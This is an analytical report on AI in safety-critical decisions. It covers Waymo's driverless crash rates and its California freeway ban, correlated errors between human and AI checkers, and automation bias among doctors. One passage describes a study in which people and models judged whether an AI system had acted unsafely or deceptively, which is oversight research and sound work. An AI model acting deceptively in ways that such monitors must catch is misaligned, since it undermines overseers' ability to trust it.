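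The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists. It is strong evidence for letting AI make the safety-critical decision of which X-rays a second radiologist should read. It gives no evidence for letting AI screen women alone, because at least one radiologist read every X-ray in both groups.

### Driverless cars

Driving is the main field in which AI already makes safety-critical decisions by itself on a large scale. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo estimates the reduction at 82 per cent for these crashes and 95 per cent for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

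Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then raises the human injury rate, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary so much by place. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco, for example, and 1.95 in Phoenix.

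The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to challenge, because it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The reduction also depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark prediction of 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with a predicted 169, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

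Waymo has an interest in such figures, though it publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The reduction was 68 per cent for all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. That reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small.

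The two analyses are less independent than they look because both use the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and Waymo's own count of its miles. Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily, but other driverless companies do not provide theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the present reporting system could not monitor a large expansion.

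### Closed freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as calling this an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a closed stretch of Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. Its service on ordinary streets continued.

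Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. Its cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in the spring, including seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and then returned to the freeways in June.

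In November, Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision and concerns intersections where police direct traffic. NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

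The 82 per cent figure does not address the department's concern because it excludes freeways. Even if it included them, the freeway closures would not add to an injury rate, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. The department treated the closures as a failure without waiting for someone to be hurt, just as a chemical company would treat a stuck shutdown valve as a failure without waiting for a fire.

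### Should the better average performer decide?

Some people argue that once an AI system causes less harm on average than people do, it should take over the decision, because every delay leads to more deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, taking them all off the road for six months would lead to about 23 more such crashes. Regulators rarely have to answer for these crashes, because nobody can identify the people who would have been spared.

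The estimate assumes that each driverless mile replaces a mile driven by an average driver. But driverless cars travel some of those miles to collect passengers, which people driving their own cars would not have done, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. The number of crashes prevented is therefore probably lower than estimated, but unlikely to be zero.

Critics reply that the average driver is a low standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough calculation, if impaired and distracted drivers covered 5 per cent of the miles and had half of the injury crashes, the other drivers would have 3.77 × 0.5 ÷ 0.95 = 1.98 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 66 per cent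 lower. For the other drivers to match Waymo, the impaired and distracted drivers would need to have 83 per cent of the injury crashes.

So this objection reduces Waymo's lead without removing it. It is stronger in industries that already exclude the worst performers. A plant can test its operators for alcohol and limit their hours, so an AI system that beats the average motorist by a wide margin might not beat those operators.

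A second objection is that the AI's errors may harm different people than human errors do. The evidence from city streets goes against this. Waymo's figures show 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. The objection is much stronger on freeways. Road workers gain little from somebody else's taxi ride, and the closure is there to protect them. If driverless cars made their work more dangerous, fewer crashes elsewhere would not obviously make up for it. However, human driving also exposes people to risks they did not agree to, such as pedestrians hit by tired drivers.

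Responsibility is mainly a problem when a person and an AI system share a decision. Waymo owns its cars and controls their software, so it is fairly clear that Waymo is responsible for them. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the state's new rules also allow police to cite driverless vehicles. In medicine, Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although physicians have little time to do so. A doctor could be blamed either for rejecting good advice or for accepting bad advice. But this problem comes from how the work is organised, and better rules could solve it without any change in the AI.

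### Fewer errors and more harm

The most serious objection is that an average can hide rare, severe failures. Even 271 million miles are too few to measure a death rate precisely, and the system that makes fewer errors can still cause more harm.

Suppose a group of doctors and an AI system each handle the same 10,000 consultations. The numbers are invented, but the weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe errors come from NOHARM.

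| Who decides | Mild | Moderate | Severe | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 400 | 80 | 20 | 500 | 1,520 |
| AI system | 200 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 1,960 |

The AI makes 40 per cent fewer errors but causes 29 per cent more expected harm, because it makes three times as many severe ones. If a severe error were less than 13 times as bad as a mild one, the AI would be the better choice. Wu and colleagues chose their severity weights to keep the ranking of the models stable rather than deriving them from patient outcomes, so a hospital would have to decide for itself how many missed follow-up calls are as bad as one fatal infusion.

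The argument about averages also relies on the assumption that either the doctors or the AI must handle every consultation. Suppose that 50 of the AI's 60 severe errors come from one kind of case that makes up 500 of the consultations, much as the dangerous radiology errors were concentrated in a few questions. The hospital could give those 500 to the doctors and leave the rest to the AI. If the doctors made errors in those cases at their usual rate, and the AI's milder errors were spread evenly across all consultations, the total would fall to 210 mild, 42 moderate and 11 severe errors. The weighted harm would be 810, far lower than for either the doctors or the AI alone. Even if all 20 of the doctors' severe errors came from those 500 cases, the weighted harm would be 1,266, still lower than for the doctors alone.

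California divided driving in much the same way, by keeping Waymo off the freeways and letting it continue on city streets. A dangerous consultation is harder to recognise in advance than a freeway, because it may look routine. The models' own confidence would not reliably identify it either. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly. Without outside information, the models' confidence averaged 95 per cent for right answers and 88 per cent for dangerous ones.

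## How much protection does a second check give when errors coincide?

When nobody can predict which cases an AI system will get badly wrong, a plant or hospital can have every case checked twice. If both checkers tend to miss the same cases, the second check helps much less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. Two AI models often miss the same cases. A person and an AI model do so less often, which makes them better checks on each other, but their errors still coincide more often than they would by chance.

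### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss 5 per cent of faults, and either one can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of cases. More generally, if each misses a share *p* and their misses have correlation *r*:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that always miss the same faults. At a correlation of 0.5, 2.6 per cent of faults get past both checkers, more than ten times the share that would get past independent checkers. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the share is 0.7 per cent.

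Correlation between checkers' errors matters most when errors are rare. If two checkers each miss one fault in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they would both miss one in a million. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would both miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

Protection also depends on how the checks are combined. If the plant shuts down only when both checkers report a fault, a fault gets through whenever either checker misses it. If each checker independently misses 5 per cent of faults, the pair would miss 9.75 per cent, so adding the second check would nearly double the misses while reducing needless shutdowns.

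### Why separate checkers fail together

Some common-cause failures come from something the safeguards share, such as a gauge that feeds both the controller and the alarm, or a technician who miscalibrates two gauges. But checkers can also fail together without sharing any parts. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

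The usual explanation for coinciding errors is that some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose one alarm in ten is hard, and a checker misses 41 per cent of the hard ones and 1 per cent of the rest, which is 5 per cent overall. Two such checkers working separately will both miss 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.7 per cent of alarms, instead of the 0.25 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.30, and it comes entirely from differences in difficulty between alarms.

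Nuclear analysts have long allowed for this when one human error follows another. THERP, the older handbook behind many of SPAR-H's figures, calculates the chance of a second error after a first one as:

d + (1 − d) × p

Here *p* is the second error's nominal probability and *d* is the degree of dependence. The analyst chooses a level of dependence by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time.

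| Dependence | d | A nominal probability of 0.01 becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

For two checkers with equal error rates, *d* equals the correlation *r*. So even "low" dependence makes the second error six times as likely.

The three middle values have no documented basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. In a preliminary study of students starting up a simulated reactor, Yang and Park estimated the dependence within eight pairs of actions at 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's "moderate" level.

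Those estimates are probably too high. Each is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. Yang and Park also assumed that the students would fail at the second action once in 1,000 attempts if the two actions were independent, although the students failed at one of the steps a third of the time. Assuming one failure in ten instead would lower the smallest estimate from 20 to 11 per cent.

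Under newer guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for example by leaving less time, and then adjust the probability of the second error to reflect those conditions. This takes more work than picking a level from a table, but it shows a designer what to fix.

### Do several AI models count as several checks?

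*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, rather than the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

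Identical wrong answers are particularly dangerous. If the column's outlet is blocked but both models diagnose a faulty gauge, the crew will probably feel reassured. If one model diagnosed a faulty feed pump instead, the disagreement would at least warn the crew.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent.

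The 15 models in the study by Manrique and colleagues averaged only about 75 per cent, so the vote was far better than a model picked at random. The paper's conclusion that voting does not help holds only for someone who already knows which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the paper's inference that the group "knows" the answer. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

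Two of the ten hardest questions concerned an official resolution that the prompt did not include, so adding more models would not have helped with them.

The correlation can be turned into an effective number of independent judges. Suppose *k* judges each make an estimate with variance *v*, and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is v × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. The average of *n* independent judges would have variance v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives:

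n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

However many judges there are, *n* can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2 independent judges. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the upper limit at that correlation however many models are used.

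A correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much these models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who gave the right odds on every event would therefore have identical errors, and a correlation of 1, without either making a mistake.

Tests with definite answers give lower correlations, but a panel is still worth fewer independent votes than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong one time in eleven. Some of these errors may be defensible, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people and the sentences were often ambiguous. Across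 three such data sets, human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by the same formula.

Part of the correlation comes from the tuning that makes models helpful. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared small models before and after training on preferred answers. In one model, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Ten copies of another model were worth only 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were hardly better. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, so a company that wants a second AI opinion should at least use a different model.

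### Do people and AI fail on different cases?

People and AI fail on partly different cases. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people and four leading models real and AI-generated photographs of the kind used as evidence in disputes, such as photographs of damaged goods. Correctness on each image correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 between a person and a model. All four models missed the same fake 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 9.9 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

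One fake image showed burnt toast with fresh raw tomatoes. All four models classified it as real, and GPT-5.1's output described the lighting and textures as natural. A participant rejected it because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes.

The correlation is low partly because the models were more cautious than people about calling an image fake. The models never called a real photograph fake, while people did so 36 per cent of the time. This difference makes their errors less alike but does not help anyone catch more fakes. People and models both did worst on images from the same generator, as the explanation about hard cases would predict.

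Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of which involved deciding whether an AI system had acted unsafely or deceptively. The correlation between people and models was 0.41, and between two models it was 0.60. A vote of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time. Both were wrong on 22.0 per cent of items, but would both have been wrong on only 13.0 per cent if their errors had been independent.

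Someone who always knew which of the two sources to believe would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the answers using signs of confidence, such as the model's own rating or how often its repeated answers agreed. On average, even the best rule for each set-up did slightly worse than the better source alone. A crew that only needs a warning can act whenever either checker objects, but a crew that needs a diagnosis still has to choose between them.

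Errors can also be almost independent. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 research proposals. The models and the panel were both wrong on 22.5 per cent of the proposals, close to the 21.7 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The sample is small and the experts were right only 42 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence about work that trained people usually get right.

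Because the overlap varies so much between tasks, Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure it before adopting a model. Clinicians would record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and reviewers would count how often both were wrong. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5 per cent of 1,000 cases, the model in 7.5 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. That is about twice the 0.71 per cent expected if the errors were independent, although the correlation between them is only about 0.1.

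Checking whether errors coincide takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the joint error rate might exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. At the example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent with 20,000. Few hospitals could review 20,000 cases, so most would have to assume some correlation.

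### Is a mediocre AI checker worth having?

No current model exceeded 70 per cent at identifying hazards on the LabSafety Bench test, so its developers judged them all unsafe for laboratories. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, replies that the important figure is how often the person and the AI both miss a hazard. If a researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and the AI misses 30 per cent, Radpour calculates that both miss only 6 per cent, which assumes that their errors are independent. The benefit is greatest on a night shift, when a tired researcher might miss half.

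Radpour describes the errors as weakly correlated, but multiplying 0.2 by 0.3 assumes no correlation at all. With unequal miss rates *p* and *q*, the formula becomes:

chance that both miss = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 are close to those that Tan and Shi found between people and models.

| Hazards missed, per cent | Person alone | With AI, r = 0 | With AI, r = 0.3 | With AI, r = 0.4 |
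|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested researcher | 20 | 6 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Tired researcher | 50 | 15 | 21.9 | 24.2 |

The argument still holds, but less strongly. When the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the AI prevents a third of the rested researcher's misses and half of the tired researcher's.

Its other assumptions are more doubtful. Radpour treats false alarms as a mere inconvenience, but people would soon ignore an AI that flagged everything, even though it would miss no hazards. Another assumption is that the researcher stays as careful as before, but people who see an AI's answer first tend to repeat its mistakes. At a correlation of 0.3, the whole benefit would disappear if the researcher's miss rate rose from 20 to about 44 per cent.

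Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows that an AI's predictions are informative but not how accurate they are. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, the person can use its predictions in a way that is guaranteed to help. If the correlation is positive, the guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between human and LLM forecasts, and telling the LLM to look for factors that others had missed did not reliably remove them.

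Assuming that failures are independent could lead an engineer to buy a shutdown that isn't reliable enough for the distillation column. Suppose an AI adviser, like the operator, fails on one alarm in ten, and either can stop the overfilling. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one alarm in 100. The older plant's 0.004 fires a year would drop to 0.0004, and a shutdown that failed once in 40 demands would meet the limit of 0.00001. If their failures had a correlation of 0.3, both would fail on 3.7 alarms in 100, and the same shutdown would allow 0.000037 fires a year, nearly four times the limit.

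### Choosing checks that differ

A company could try to pick models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used file compression on 38 models' answers to ordinary chat questions to measure how different the models were. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share a lot of structure. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the result that came only from the answers' length and mix of characters.

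Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three models agreed. The method needs no questions with known answers, but it removes only about one wrong answer in ten. Tieman and Markou think the gain is modest partly because the models, which came from 20 providers, differ so little.

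A check that brings in new information may help more. Five models that read the same faulty gauge all start from the same wrong number, even if they reason differently. If the column has a sight glass, a window that shows the liquid inside, the field operator can look at the liquid instead of relying on the gauge.

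## What happens to human judgement when AI gives the advice?

Good AI advice usually makes people's decisions more accurate, though many people still stick to a wrong answer. Bad advice leads some people to give up a right one. So an operator who has just read an AI system's diagnosis of the column is no longer a fully independent check on that diagnosis.

### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an early form of the monitoring paradox in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants. Designers who think people are unreliable still leave them to watch the machine and do the tasks the designers could not automate. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators who rarely have to step in get little practice.

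Suppose the plant installs software that offers a diagnosis with every alarm. After forty correct diagnoses, operators check less because calling up the trend from the second gauge feels like wasted effort. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequate independent checking. It causes errors of omission, when people miss a fault that the software did not flag, and errors of commission, when they act on a wrong recommendation. Much of the early research concerned aviation, but *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and some patients got drugs they did not need.

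Even operators who check the software's answer see it before they form their own, so it can act as an anchor and pull their judgement towards it. Attention also slips on quiet shifts, as it did in Mackworth's pointer experiment.

People who only watch a machine also lose track of the situation, as Fitts and colleagues warned. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator who no longer works out why the level is moving may still see the number but not understand what it means or predict how it will change. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the pilots never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

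In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that AI makes Bainbridge's problem worse. As a system becomes more capable and adaptable, people find it harder to understand its limits and make up for its failings, and more natural language makes it harder for them to judge how far to trust the system. Endsley also thought AI was not intelligent enough for many of its intended uses, but this point has become outdated faster than the others.

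### Doctors and cited answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the benefits and harms of AI advice in dermatology. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, the doctor saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

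Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one doctor did worse with CORA. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Wrong | 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | 44 stayed wrong |

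Doctors gave up 17 of 48 right answers after CORA gave them wrong advice. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent) when they thought no passage supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8 per cent) when they thought at least one did. A passage could cover the right disease and drug without showing that the answer was correct, and doctors did not reliably notice the difference.

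When CORA was right, a passage that appeared to support its answer was associated with better decisions. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer accepted CORA's correction 76.9 per cent of the time with such a passage and 34 per cent without one. Developers add citations so that people can check an answer, but here doctors sometimes seem to have relied on the citation instead of checking.

The groups of 25 and 23 decisions are small, so the true value of the 34.8 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. Some of the overall gain may have come from doctors thinking about each question twice. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older model that a clinic can run on its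 own computers. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the study does not show whether doctors would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

### Why the rates differ

Other studies report quite different rates of harm from wrong advice, partly because they count different things.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. An answer counted as right if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because 25 per cent is the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7 per cent, experts changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong AI advice, while in 29 they changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing correct advice. Yet their average error fell from 13.6 to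 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Some of the 38 changes may be ordinary noise, since pathologists also change their answers between readings without AI.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) scored doctors' written diagnoses and next steps before and after the doctors consulted a system built on GPT-4. Scores rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent.

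*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested the effect of deliberately planted errors, whereas the AI in the previous two studies made its own mistakes. The trial recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, but for a randomly chosen half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. That group scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors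 did so. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

The largest of these experiments involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent, which presumably means participants worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Notes pointing to the relevant data made little difference when the prediction appeared as a solid red bar.

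The share of all decisions that wrong advice spoils is the product of two numbers:

spoiled decisions = share where the person is right and the AI wrong × share of those in which the person gives in

CORA was wrong in 48 of 736 cases, and doctors followed its wrong advice in 17 of those 48, or 2.3 per cent of all cases. If CORA had been wrong on half of the questions, as ChatGPT was for the misled doctors in Pakistan, and the doctors had otherwise behaved the same, the figure would have been about 18 per cent. A plant therefore can't apply a rate from one of these studies to its own operators. It needs to know how often its own staff follow wrong advice from the software they use.

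The effect of wrong advice also varies with experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI had suggested a category for each X-ray. The least and most experienced readers both got about 80 per cent right when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In their study, a ten-second limit did not make harmful changes more common, but the average error in those cases was 28 points instead of 19.

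Doctors may copy AI advice less in real consultations than in written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not, and found the two sets almost indistinguishable. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could easily miss cases where a doctor occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion.

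### Ignoring good advice

Under-reliance, or failing to use correct advice, can cause more errors than following wrong advice. In the CORA study, doctors kept 61 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected, and gave up 17 right ones after wrong advice. Physicians in the NOHARM study likewise left out many good recommendations from GPT-5.4.

Radiologists have shown the same habit. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which an AI model beat 78 per cent of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays. Giving the radiologists the model's output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Experts may be especially prone to discounting such advice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article by Emanuel and colleagues,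 reports that people were averse to algorithmic advice in 75 per cent of studies on the subject, and that the aversion was strongest among people with high expertise.

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Warning operators that the software makes mistakes could stop some of them from abandoning a right answer for wrong advice, but it could also lead them to dismiss a correct warning that the column is filling, which can start a fire in a plant.

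### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

How well people and AI performed together depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and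 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, about 5 percentage points more than the doctors who used it. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors but ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases that it had got right. Emanuel and colleagues argue from similar results that supervision by doctors may sometimes lower accuracy. Two of the four have commercial positions in autonomous care, according to epocrates. Nearly all the evidence also comes from written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and typed up the findings. The equivalent on the column would be an alarm where the prompt already included the field operator's observations.

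In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled described experiments that told participants whether they had been right, and a typical session had 30 trials and no practice. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, human–AI pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, pairs did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result. Feedback would also be hard to provide in a control room, where serious upsets are rare.

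### Do skills fade?

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors in Poland became worse at finding growths unaided after their hospitals introduced an AI system that flags suspicious areas on the screen. The share of colonoscopies done without AI that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal rather than proof, because the study only compared the periods before and after the introduction, and the patients or the workload could also have changed.

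A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used AI, but their rate afterwards was not significantly different from their starting rate, so they showed no lasting gain or loss of skill.

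The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, because its margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Both studies also concern spotting something on a screen, which doctors kept doing many times a week. An operator who relies on software to diagnose rare upsets would get far less practice, which is what Bainbridge worried about.

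### Which remedies work?

Asking people to judge before they see the advice is meant to protect against anchoring. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 American doctors. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, those who gave their own answer first scored 82, and doctors without AI scored 75. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups could be chance, since the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points. But the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

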